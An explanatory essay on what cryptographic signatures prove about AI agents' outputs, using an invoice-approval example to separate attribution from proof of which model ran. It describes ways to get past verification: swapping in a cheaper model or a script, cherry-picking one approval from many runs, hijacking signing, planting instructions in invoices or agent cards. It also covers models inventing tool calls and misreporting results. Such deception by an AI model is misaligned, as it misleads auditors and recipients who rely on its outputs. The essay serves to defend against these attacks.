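# What cryptographic signatures prove about the outputs of AI agents, and what they leave unproved

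## Who signs what when an AI agent sends a message

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads inputs, chooses actions and calls tools. It can look up an order, send an email or push code to a repository without a person approving each step. As companies let agents deal with outsiders, those outsiders need a way to tell real messages from forged ones. Digital signatures, already common in electronic payments and software distribution, are the obvious tool. The agent's software uses a secret key to compute a short value from the message, then attaches that value to the message. The recipient can then check which key signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since.

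The signature will pass that check even if an agent declares that it runs on one language model but sends text that came from another, or that a person typed. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much this matters and what, if anything, should be done about it.

For example, a company that buys parts from a supplier might use an AI agent to handle its accounts. The agent's published description names a language model, M. The agent reads an invoice and sends the supplier a signed approval for 4,800 dollars. The supplier then has to decide how much to rely on that approval.

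### One message, step by step

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model plus the software that gives it memory and other basic functions. Different parties often run these two parts. According to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), many deployed agents get their model's answers from another firm over a web interface, and the operator runs only fairly light code that writes the prompts and connects the tools.

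The firm that runs the model is the *provider*. The *host* is whoever runs the agent's own software: here the company itself, though it could just as well hire someone to do it. A clerk in the accounts department is the *user*. The *tools* are the services that the agent calls, such as one that extracts the text of an invoice, and the supplier is the *recipient*. (The recipient may be software too. In A2A, short for Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, a "client agent" makes requests for a user and a "remote agent" receives them.)

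OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the traffic between an application and a model into five steps. For the invoice they run roughly like this, with the signing added as a sixth:

1. The clerk asks the agent to deal with the invoice. The host's software puts together the clerk's words, the company's standing instructions and a list of tools, writes "M" in the field for the model's name, and sends all of it to the provider. It adds an API key, a secret string that identifies the company's account.
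2. The provider runs a model and returns a *tool call*, a piece of structured text with the name of the invoice-reading tool and the file to open.
3. The host's code runs that tool and gets the text of the invoice.
4. The host sends a second request, now with the invoice text in it.
5. The provider returns another tool call: send an approval, with this invoice number and the amount 4,800.
6. The host's software writes the approval, signs it with the agent's private key and sends it to the supplier.

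The model only returns text. As OpenAI tells its customers, the application's developer has to write the code that carries out a tool call, and in this set-up the same code signs the message. "The agent signed it" therefore means that software under the host's control signed the message after the model returned an answer.

### Hash, key pair, signature, certificate

Signing usually starts with a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a value of fixed length. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for federal agencies, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that gives a hash value chosen in advance, or two different inputs that give the same hash value. The hash can therefore stand in for the text. If someone changes 4,800 to 48,000 in a message, its hash changes too.

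The signer also needs a *key pair*, two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and may hand the public key to anyone. Write *m* for the message and *H* for the hash function. The signer computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends *m* and *s* together. The recipient hashes the message that actually arrived and computes

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*),

which comes out as valid or invalid. Someone without the private key cannot feasibly make an *s* that passes for a different message. That *s* is the *signature*. (EdDSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves and a common choice in agent designs, takes in the whole message and does its hashing internally. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

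So far the supplier has tied the approval only to a key, which is a number that doesn't identify its owner. NIST gives the example of a prankster who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. A *certificate* addresses this problem with a statement that ties a public key to a named owner. A trusted third party, the *issuer* or certification authority, signs the certificate after asking the owner for proof of identity. The supplier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate just as it checks the company's signature on the approval. The supplier must already have the issuer's public key and some reason to trust the issuer.

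An agent's declared model can appear in its certificate, alongside the name and the key, or in the agent's description. Version 1.0 of A2A lets the owner of an "agent card", a file listing what an agent can do, sign that card. Grigor and colleagues print a sample identity document for a trading agent that names the exact version of GPT-4o it uses and details how an outsider could check the claim. The agent cards they compare it with contain only the description. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training data and test results. Model cards are disclosures, and nothing cryptographic links them to the model that is running. A certificate issuer can check a company's registration papers without checking what answers the agent's requests.

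### Where the keys sit

| Party | Part in the example | Secrets it holds | What it normally signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | Asks the agent to deal with the invoice | A login | Nothing |
| Host (the company) | Runs the agent's software and carries out tool calls | The agent's private key; the API key | The approval |
| Provider | Runs a model and returns its answers | The private key behind its web certificate | The opening of the encrypted connection, not the answers |
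| Tools | Return the invoice text, send the approval | Credentials of their own | Nothing |
| Issuer | Checks who the company is | The issuer's private key | The certificate |
| Recipient (the supplier) | Checks the approval | None needed, only public keys | Nothing |

The host sends the API key with every request, and anyone who copies it can use it from any machine, whereas the private key stays where it is and only signatures are sent. Most agents today seem to rely on copyable secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. The paper also reports a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers, 2,117 of them still valid.

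Open-source servers may not represent what a company's accounts department runs, but figures for organisations show a similar pattern. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity. The agent in the example is better equipped than most because it has its own key pair and certificate.

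Ganesan proposes a four-level scale for how well a private key is protected. At the lowest level, the key is in ordinary software, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. At the second, the operating system or cloud platform protects it without separate hardware. At the third, a dedicated security chip holds the key and signs on request without ever releasing it. At the highest, protected hardware also isolates the agent's own code and can report what it loaded, which is called attestation. The security chip stops a thief from copying the key, but it doesn't control what the host's software sends it to sign.

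Several designs keep the key out of the host's agent software. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for messages between agents, gives all the keys to a separate signing service that keeps its own log of the agent's actions; the agent can request a signature but never holds a key. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent calls sign with their own keys, which neither the agent nor its operator can access. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) puts a gateway in front of the model to sign its answers and a small program beside the agent to check them. This covers part of the route that the company's signature does not, because the company signs only at step 6. If a relay between provider and host changed 480 to 4,800 at step 5, the company would sign the wrong figure and its signature would still be valid.

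### What the supplier might ask

With the approval in hand and the signature verified, the supplier could want to know any of these things:

- Who signed it?
- Has anyone changed it since?
- Is it fresh, or a copy of an older approval?
- Which model produced it?
- From which input?
- Was it the right decision?

*Attribution* means showing which key, and so which named party, signed a message. This takes both the mathematics, which identifies the key, and the certificate, which links the key to the company. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent or its actions to a person or corporation, and compare it to licence plates, which lead to someone who can answer for the car, whoever was driving. They point out that agents are not legal entities, so if attribution stopped at the agent, the supplier would have nobody to send a demand to. A compromised agent, one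 whose valid key an attacker or a dishonest host controls, produces signatures that verify like any others, so its messages are still attributed to the company.

*Message integrity* means that a message has not changed since the signer signed it. It covers only the signed text. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pay in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. The commerce protocol can specify the merchant, the order, the amount and the intermediary that submits the payment, but the token's code enforces only the fields that the payer's wallet signed. Of the 26,653 payment authorisations sampled, 98.7% went through by a route open to anyone who held the signature, though this figure does not show that anyone abused it. Similarly, if the agent signs "approved, 4,800 dollars" and leaves out the invoice number, someone can attach the approval to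 a different invoice and the signature will still verify.

Freshness needs extra fields, since a valid signature is just as valid on the second copy. Ghosh's messages include an identifier, a timestamp and a *nonce*, a random value for one-time use, and the receiver keeps a record so as to act on each message only once. The verifier in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise accepts an agent's output only if the hash, the signature, the key's identifier, the period of validity and the nonce all match. If the host has signed these fields along with the text, the supplier can settle the matter without asking anything about models. (A fresh message can of course report something that was true last week and isn't now.)

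*Computational fidelity* covers the next two questions. It is the property that the declared model, run on the stated input, produced the output. If *x* is everything sent to the provider (the instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice text) and *y* is the answer that came back, then fidelity requires that M, run on *x*, produced *y*. It fails if the provider or the host used some other model, or if someone altered the invoice text before M received it. Grigor and colleagues, who treat the host as the main adversary, list both failures, along with a host that makes up outputs.

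Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so M may give different answers to the same *x* on different runs. Fidelity therefore requires that M actually produced the approval in a run. Grigor and colleagues rule out text that somebody composed to look plausible, even if M could have written it. A host could still cheat by running M twenty times on a doubtful invoice, getting nineteen refusals and one approval, and sending only the approval. That approval would be faithful, but it would mislead the supplier about how M usually responds to that invoice. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework authenticates single outputs and does not yet stop the host from choosing among them.

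The decision could still be wrong. M could read the true invoice, run exactly as declared, and approve a bill for parts that never arrived, when a different model could have got it right. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), which includes invoice approval among its examples, proposes that an agent should attach a mathematical proof that an action satisfies a formal rule before anyone accepts the action. This could work well for a rule such as "no approval above 5,000 dollars without a purchase order", whichever model had answered. It is harder to write a formal rule that checks whether the parts arrived.

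Recipients differ in how far down the list they need to go. A supplier who wants its 4,800 dollars may be satisfied once it knows that the company signed this approval for this invoice, since it can hold the company to the approval whatever software wrote it. An auditor who spent a month testing M before clearing it to approve invoices also needs to know whether M produced the approval, because those tests are no evidence about a cheaper model used in its place. The auditor then has to decide whose word to accept. The company could vouch for the model, the provider could sign the model's answers, or a chip maker's hardware could report what the machine loaded. With a mathematical proof of the computation, the auditor would hardly need to take anyone's word. Running M again on the same invoice might also remove that need.

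## Why a valid signature says nothing about which model ran

The supplier's software has checked the approval for 4,800 dollars and found the signature valid. What that result proves depends on cryptographers' exact definition of a secure signature scheme, which concerns forgery by someone who doesn't have the private key.

### What the definition of security covers

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the standard definition in 1988. Its name is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA, and it describes a game between an attacker and a referee:

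1. The referee generates a key pair, gives the attacker the public key and keeps the private key.
2. The attacker picks any message, and the referee signs it. The attacker can repeat this many times and can choose each message after studying the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker hands over a message *m*\* and a signature *s*\*.
4. The attacker wins if *s*\* verifies for *m*\* and the referee never signed *m*\*.

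A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins more than a negligible share of the time:

Pr[Verify(public key, *H*(*m*\*), *s*\*) = valid, and *m*\* is new] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is roughly the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. The rules favor the attacker, who can collect a huge number of signatures and wins by forging one on any new message, even gibberish.

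But the definition assumes that the attacker never gets the private key. Anyone who has the key can run Sign instead of forging a signature. The definition is right to allow this, since a key's owner should be able to sign anything, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover a compromised agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a proposal for certifying agents and the tools they use, assumes that the attacker cannot forge signatures but can take over a number of agents.

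An attacker can also get around the guarantee without seeing the key. Suppose a security chip holds the key and signs whatever the agent's software submits. An attacker who controls that software can get a signature on any message they choose, like the player at step 2 of the game. Those messages don't count as forgeries, because the key's legitimate holder signed them.

### Two programs, one message

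Take one particular approval and call it *m*. It contains the amount, the invoice number, a timestamp, a nonce and the words "model: M". Two different programs could have sent it:

- Program A sends the invoice to M, gets the approval back and signs it.
- Program B never contacts M. It fills in the same text from a template, or takes it from a cheaper model, and signs it with the same key.

Sign takes two inputs, the private key and the hash of the message, and both are the same for programs A and B. Ed25519, a common form of EdDSA, signs without randomness, so A and B produce identical signatures. Some other schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the two signatures may differ, but they come from the same probability distribution. The certificate is also the same, because the issuer signed it before either program ran.

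So any procedure the supplier applies to the certificate, the key, the message and the signature will accept B exactly as often as A. Longer keys or a better signature scheme wouldn't change this. Unforgeability holds only against attackers with limited computing power, but this argument holds even if the recipient has unlimited computing power, because the data contain no difference to find.

Putting the model's name in the signed text doesn't prove which model ran either. In Zhou's design, each log record includes the model version and random seed, along with hashes of the input and output. The signature protects the recorded version from later changes, but it doesn't show whether the agent recorded the correct version.

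The argument does have a limit, which is that it fixes the message. Over a long text, or many short ones, A and B will usually write different things, and the wording is then evidence about which program wrote it. Assume that whoever sent the message had the key. Bayes' rule gives the odds that M ran, once the supplier has seen *m* and *s*:

odds(M ran | *m*, *s*) = odds(M ran) × [P(*m* | M ran) / P(*m* | M did not run)] × [P(*s* | *m*, M ran) / P(*s* | *m*, M did not run)]

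The last bracket, the signature's own contribution, equals 1. The middle bracket is the evidence in the wording. The signature can still affect the starting odds because it identifies the company, and a supplier that has dealt with the company for years may start with a better opinion of it. But that opinion is about the company, and the supplier had to get it from somewhere other than the signature.

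How well an answer's wording identifies the model that wrote it depends on the task. Zhou gave the same prompts to nine models from seven providers, at the least random setting, and compared the answers character by character. On average, two answers from the same model matched at 53.8% of positions, and answers from different models matched at 11.4%. The ratio between the same-model and different-model rates was 12.2 for mathematics but only 2.6 for JSON, the structured format that software often uses for tool calls. An invoice approval is more like the JSON task. If the form has room only for a yes or no and a copied figure, M and a much cheaper model may well write the same characters.

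### The attack on the invoice

Normally, the company's agent sends the invoice text to M and waits for a tool call. Suppose someone replaces that part of the software with a ten-line script that approves any invoice under 5,000 dollars. The script copies the amount and invoice number, adds "model: M" and passes the text to the usual signing routine. The supplier's software then runs its checks.

| Check | If M answered | If the script answered |
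|---|---|---|
| Issuer's signature on the certificate | Valid | Valid |
| Certificate in date and not revoked | Yes | Yes |
| Model named in the message matches the certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the agent's tool list matches the certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Company's signature on the approval | Valid | Valid |
| Timestamp recent and nonce unused | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier log records unaltered | Yes | Yes |

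The tool-list check comes from Zhou's design, in which an agent loses access if it acquires a tool that its certificate doesn't cover. The script didn't change the tools, so the hash still matches. Each log record contains the hash of the one before, which makes earlier records hard to change but doesn't stop the script from adding a false new one. The provider's billing records would show that nobody called M for this invoice, but none of the supplier's checks involves the provider.

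The supplier may well get its money anyway, but the auditor's month of tests has no bearing on this decision.

### Who could do it

An outsider who steals the key can sign from any machine. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, describe an attacker who runs a malicious program in place of the real one, signs its output with the stolen key, and presents the output as the agent's. The signature passes the recipient's check. Once the company notices, it can ask the issuer to revoke the certificate.

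A host's own code writes the model's name in each request to the provider, so a host that wants to save money can request a cheaper model and still put "M" in the signed approvals. The provider could also make the switch, returning a cheaper model's answers to a host that asked for M. The host would then sign a false statement in good faith. Grigor and colleagues exclude this second possibility from their analysis by assuming that the provider behaves as specified.

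If a chip or a separate service guards the key, an attacker can hijack the signing process and leave the key where it is. Revoking the certificate does little good here while the attacker still controls the agent's software, since the replacement key will sign for the attacker too. (Hiding instructions in the invoice for M to follow is a different attack. M really does run in that case, so the computation is faithful even though the decision is bad.)

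A dishonest owner can also misuse a signing key. The key has not been stolen and the owner is entitled to use it, so there is nothing to revoke. Grigor and colleagues report that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise digital tokens or authorise salary payments. They cite these incidents to show how much control a host has over an agent that the public believes is independent, not to show that signatures failed. But signatures would hardly have helped, because the developers could have signed any altered outputs themselves.

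### Precedents in signed software

Software companies have signed their updates for decades so that customers' computers can reject tampered copies. This protection failed in 2020 at SolarWinds, whose Orion product many companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company's build system and planted a program that replaced one source file with a backdoored version during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the finished updates with its ordinary certificate and distributed them, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers didn't need to forge a signature or steal the key, because the company's own process signed the altered software.

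Package registries have since added provenance records, which are signed statements of which repository and which build process produced a package. These records only narrow the gap. In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for image recognition, to publish releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The provenance records were valid and accurate about where the packages came from, because the project's own build process had produced them.

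Grigor and colleagues point out that code signing ties a program to its publisher before the program runs, but does not guarantee anything about the program's output. A software package is a fixed file, so investigators who have the source code and a repeatable build process can rebuild it and compare the two copies. An agent's message is harder to check because it comes from a single run of a model, often with random choices, and the recipient may not have access to that model.

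### Zhou's three requirements

Zhou puts the general point in six words, "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity", and builds a scheme of three requirements around it:

- G1, capability integrity: cryptography ties the agent's identity to its model and to every tool it can use, and any change to them invalidates the certificate until a person or organisation approves it.
- G2, behavioural verifiability: someone else can independently verify that the agent carried out the computation that its certificate declares.
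- G3, interaction auditability: every exchange with another agent or a person leaves a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Certificates, signatures and hashes can largely achieve G1 and G3. A compromised agent can satisfy both while running any model, so G2 needs something more. G1 also guarantees less about the model than it seems to. The certificate contains the provider's name and the model's name and version, and Zhou concedes that a provider of closed-source models or tools could change the implementation without changing the description.

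Zhou's tests used a research assistant made up of several agents that called Claude models. In one attack, an agent certified for Claude Sonnet 4 used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the G1 check caught the mismatch. This check compares names, so it presumably works only when the agent's software reports the model it really calls. In another attack, the agent's certificate and model name matched, but it sent text supplied by the attacker. The G1 and G3 checks passed, and only a re-run of the declared model exposed the attack, with a similarity score of 0.00 against a threshold of 0.85. A score of zero suggests the text had nothing to do with the task, and an attacker who supplied relevant text would be harder to catch.

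Zhou lists twelve kinds of attack on agents and counts how many succeed when one requirement is missing. When G2 is missing, the paper consistently lists model substitution and the leaking of data through altered outputs as undefended, but it includes blame-shifting between agents in one place and omits it elsewhere.

### What it means to run the declared model

A signature check evaluates one formula, Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), in which a model or program can appear only as text inside *m*. Two of the proposals for verifying agents replace this formula with one that includes a model or program directly.

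Lin and colleagues treat the agent's program as its identity. The owner registers a commitment *C*, a kind of fingerprint of the program *P*. With each output *y*, the agent supplies a proof that

*P*(*x*<sub>pub</sub>, *x*<sub>prv</sub>) = *y* and Commit(*P*) = *C*,

where *x*<sub>pub</sub> stands for the public inputs and *x*<sub>prv</sub> for the private ones. A different program has a different fingerprint, so a thief who runs one can't produce a valid proof, even with the agent's signing key. The threat model is accordingly much harsher than in the signature game: the attacker may have the keys, control the machine and feed the agent false data.

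In the design that Lin and colleagues present, *P* is the agent's own program, and the language model is a remote service. *P* doesn't include the model's forward pass, the calculation that turns its input into output, although Zhou describes the system as proving the entire pass. The proof covers the model's answer only by showing that it arrived over an authenticated connection to a particular server, such as OpenAI's. If the provider had answered with a smaller model, the proof would still verify. For the invoice, the proof rules out the ten-line script, but not the possibility that the provider substituted a different model.

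Grigor and colleagues also write their definition as a game, but with the host as the attacker. For an agent A, they define *L*<sub>A</sub> as the set of authentic outputs, meaning texts that appear in some valid run of A. A verification scheme is *sound* if any host with realistic computing power has at most a negligible chance of producing a text *m* outside *L*<sub>A</sub> and a proof π that the verifier accepts for *m*. An ordinary signature fails this test because the host can sign any text outside *L*<sub>A</sub> with the agent's key, and the verifier will accept it.

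Read literally, though, this set is far too large, because almost every text has some tiny chance of appearing in a run. A host that controls the prompt can also make a chosen text more likely by telling M to reply "approved, 4,800 dollars". Grigor and colleagues therefore also require that the text come from an actual run.

In symbols, a message that declares model M, input *x* and output *y* is faithful if a run of M on *x* took place and, with the random choices *r* made in that run,

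M(*x*; *r*) = *y*.

Each part of the definition rules out a particular trick. If it left out *x*, the host could use a prompt that dictates the answer. If it required only that some *r* exists, the host could write *y* first and then search for random choices that would have led to it. Recording the seed, as Zhou does, helps prevent this, provided that the host can't keep trying seeds until one gives the output it wants.

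### A chain of three agents

Companies often split a job between several agents. Suppose the clerk passes an invoice to a reader agent, which extracts the amount. A matcher agent compares the amount with the purchase order, and an approver agent writes and signs the approval. The invoice is for 480 dollars, but an attacker controls the reader, which reports 4,800 dollars.

Zhou's Chain Verifiability theorem applies to chains of agents in which each agent's certificate declares how closely others can reproduce its outputs: fully, statistically or not at all. The *chain verifiability depth* is the position of the first agent that declares "not at all", counting from the person who started the job. If that agent comes before the end of the chain, nobody can verify that any later output stems from a legitimate computation that began with that person, even if all the later agents are fully reproducible.

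The proof goes one agent at a time. Suppose the reader is the agent that nobody can reproduce, so the depth is 1. An investigator re-runs the matcher on the input it received, 4,800 dollars, and gets the same answer. This proves that the matcher worked faithfully on that figure, but not that the figure was right, because the reader could have run any model. The same limit applies to the approver, which took its input from the matcher, and to any agent after it.

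Signatures help in such an investigation because the matcher could try to escape blame by claiming it received a different input. In Zhou's log, the sender signs a hash of whatever it sends, so the matcher can't swap the input later. But if the reader and the matcher are both compromised, they can agree on a false input.

If only the last agent is irreproducible, Zhou assigns this chain a depth of 3, which is the same as for a chain of three in which every agent can be checked. The supplier in the example deals with the last agent, so it would need to look at that agent's certificate separately.

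The theorem nearly restates its own definitions, and it concerns where an output came from rather than whether it is correct. It also assumes a single line of agents, each seeing only what the previous one sent. If the clerk also gives the approver the original invoice, the approver can see for itself that the amount is 480. That repairs the damage as long as the approver relies on its own reading. Ordinary code that compares the two figures would be safer than a language model given both texts, since the reader's text might contain instructions that the model would follow.

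Zhou proposes checkpoints for the same purpose, which can be a person's review, attested hardware, or a second run of the step. A checkpoint helps only if it includes a check of the source. A manager who approves the payment after reading the matcher's summary has not checked the invoice, and running the matcher again would reproduce the reader's mistake.

Checking the result itself works well when the result is easier to check than to produce and the facts for the check don't come from the suspect agent. For instance, the matcher could compare the amount with a purchase order in the company's own database. The proofs of rule-following in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* also depend on where their facts come from. If the rule sets a limit of 5,000 dollars and the reader reports an amount of 4,800, the proof will correctly show that 4,800 is less than 5,000, whether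 or not that is the real amount.

Even a perfect check on the result doesn't answer the auditor's question. The same paper illustrates this with a table of powers in which each entry must point to the entry it builds on. A table that contains only 2² = 4 is true, but the verifier rejects it because the entry for 2¹ is missing. A supplier who wants the correct amount would be happy with the true answer, but the auditor, like the verifier, needs to know how the answer was produced.

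### Where more evidence could come from

The argument about programs A and B holds if B can use the key and the recipient looks only at the certificate, the key, the message and the signature.

An agent's designer could weaken the first assumption by limiting what the key can sign. A signing device might sign only if protected hardware reports that the approved software is running, or only if the text carries the provider's own signature. A limit on amounts is much easier to build and would cap the company's losses, although B could still sign any approval below the cap.

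To avoid relying on the second assumption, the recipient needs something B can't easily produce. One candidate is a mathematical proof that covers the model's computation as well as the agent's program. Another is rerunning M on the recorded input, which gives statistical evidence and requires access to the same version of M.

A recipient can also accept both assumptions and rely on the signer, as the supplier might. The recipient then needs to know that the certificate identifies a company it can find, and that the company will honour what its agent signed.

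## The case that an identified and accountable signer is enough

When a human clerk approves an invoice, the supplier cares whether the approval binds the company and whether the company will pay. It doesn't matter to the supplier whether the clerk checked every line or just glanced at the total. On the accountability view, an agent's approval should work the same way, so a valid signature and a certificate that names the company are enough.

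Suppose the supplier could also get proof that M ran. If M had approved the wrong amount, the supplier would still have to take that up with the company, and the proof wouldn't help it collect. Nor would the supplier lose anything if a cheaper model had approved the right amount. The company also has reasons to keep the choice of model to itself, since it may want to switch to a better model or send easy invoices to a cheaper one without asking every supplier first. As long as it pays for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to choose carefully, and it knows more about its own accounts than the supplier does.

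Most of what this requires already exists. An ordinary computer checks a signature in well under a millisecond, issuers can revoke certificates, and courts are used to arguments about who signed what. Some designers of agent identity systems seem to have the same priorities. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds open-source tools for connecting agents, lists three questions that an agent must answer with cryptography, none of which concerns the model: who created it and which organisation it represents, what it may do for the current task, and whether another system can verify both without a shared central issuer.

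### What the current schemes sign

Recipients can already get some of this from A2A's agent cards, Web Bot Auth and verifiable credentials. Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for how automated programs sign their requests to websites. A *verifiable credential* is an issuer's signed statement about an agent, which the agent can show to others.

| Scheme | What the signatures cover | What a recipient may conclude | What it must take on trust |
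|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The card: web addresses, skills, login methods, extensions | The holder of a certain key signed this card, and nobody has altered it since | That the agent has those skills and runs any model the card names |
| Web Bot Auth | The website's name, the address of the signer's key list, start and expiry times; other fields are optional | Someone with a key from that list signed those fields | Who runs the agent, what it wants and, by default, what the request contains |
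| Verifiable credential | The issuer's statements; the agent's reply, with a fresh nonce | The issuer made those statements, and the holder of the agent's key has just replied | That the issuer checked properly and the statements are still true |

An agent card is a JSON file. Two programs can write the same JSON with the fields in a different order, which changes the hash, so the signer has to put the card into a standard form before signing it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, version 0.3 of the A2A protocol introduced card signatures, and version 1.0 specified how to make them, by converting the card to canonical JSON and then signing it with a JSON Web Signature (JWS). The foundation still advises treating the card as untrusted input, partly because its text goes into a model's context. A signature wouldn't stop the card's owner from hiding instructions in that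 text.

Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the developer has to turn on each separately. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that someone who alters an unprotected card could send the client's calls to another host or remove a login requirement. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software vendor API7, points out that the client also needs its own list of acceptable signers. The signature block can include the web address of the signer's public keys, so an attacker who replaces the whole card can supply a new signature with matching keys.

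The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as providing integrity only, through JWS, and note that it leaves authorisation and identity decisions to other protocols. Message signatures seem to come from add-ons. IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a draft extension, requires receivers to verify signatures and reject expired or repeated messages. An encrypted web connection protects a message in transit but gives the supplier no proof to show a judge, because the supplier's own software could have written the same record. If the company sent its approval over A2A without such an extension, the supplier would have a signed description of the agent but no signature on the approval itself.

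Few organisations have got even that far. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an agent card, but a client that follows the standard can read the cards of only ten.

Web Bot Auth does sign individual requests, but the minimum signature covers little of each one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) requires the signature to cover the website's name or the full web address, plus the address of the signer's key list, and recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Until it expires, a signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any request to that site, whatever the method, page or body. Covering the body requires a hash of it, which the draft makes optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. If the company signed its approval this way without the hash, the supplier could change 4,800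 to 48,000 in its own records and the signature would still be valid.

Web Bot Auth also identifies a signer less fully than a certificate that names a company, because it gives only the web address where the signer publishes its keys. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) adds a file in which signers can describe their identity, purpose and expected request rate, but this information is self-reported. The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key. An operator can delete the key from its published list,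 but each website will keep accepting it until the website refreshes its stored copy of the list.

### Credentials and live probes

Verifiable credentials add an issuer who has checked some claim. They can also help a company keep its choice of model private. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another draft, puts agent cards in a format that lets the agent reveal some fields and withhold others.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what an issuer might check. The agent's owner first registers an identifier and its public keys on a blockchain, which costs an estimated 88 cents. The issuer then confirms who the owner is, sends test queries to the tools the agent lists, and runs benchmarks. A sample credential includes the agent's score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use, with a link to the full report.

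The issuer checks the declared model only before signing the credential. It sends a new prompt and looks in the response for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some models leave in their text. An agent could forward that prompt to the declared model and use another model afterwards. The experiments measure speed, storage and cost, but don't test the watermark check.

Xu and colleagues recognise that a credential goes out of date. They cite a security analysis in which a malicious A2A agent could win tasks by overstating its abilities on its card, without breaking any identity check. They therefore add two live tests:

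- The *readiness probe* is a small task that the recipient makes up on the spot. In their example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another, all before a deadline.
- The *context check* compares histories. Both sides hash their record of the conversation so far, and the agent signs its hash and sends it over.

Passing the probe shows that something behind the agent's key is online, can follow instructions and can get those tools' results in time. This is useful to know before handing over a job, but any competent model could pass, and so could an agent that forwards the task elsewhere. Matching hashes show that the agent could obtain the hash of the same conversation, but they don't show that its model has read the conversation.

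The full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or fifty pairs at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the blockchain and the language model, so a design built on signatures isn't necessarily fast.

### Receipts from the agent's own software

The clerk at the company has a different worry from the supplier's. A language model may report that it found a matching purchase order when it never looked, or misstate what a tool returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a cheap check that relies on the host's runtime, the code that carries out tool calls:

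1. After each tool call, the runtime writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as names or prices, and the time. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key.
2. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. It writes its answer and marks each claim as a tool result, an inference, an outside source or an opinion.
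3. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.

If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it invented the call. If it reports three purchase orders and the receipt records one, it misstated the result.

Basu tested this on 1,800 made-up agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught 45%.

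The benchmark has equal numbers of six kinds of error, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87%, not the reported 91%. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as Basu acknowledges. Basu writes that changing the count on a receipt would break its authentication code, but the formula in the paper leaves out the count and the facts. Both should be easy to add.

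The argument for receipts doesn't depend on the exact rates. Proof that M ran would not help the clerk here, because M may have invented the purchase order. Basu thinks users of a personal assistant rarely worry about model substitution and mostly want to know whether the assistant's claims are true. That seems right for the clerk, though not for the auditor.

The receipts don't help the supplier much either. Basu's runtime uses an HMAC, a code created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Meunier and Major ban such shared secrets from Web Bot Auth because the recipient couldn't prove to anyone else who had made the code. A public-key signature would fix this, but the host would still hold the signing key. Basu's design protects people from an unreliable model but assumes the host is honest.

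Linfeng Zhou (2026) acknowledges that assumption in *CATP*, which describes a system for recording what coding agents had permission to do. Before Claude Code or Codex runs a command, CATP checks it against a local policy and saves the decision. It later issues a receipt with a public-key signature, which an auditor can check offline in about 174 milliseconds. But Zhou writes that "the receipt cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty."

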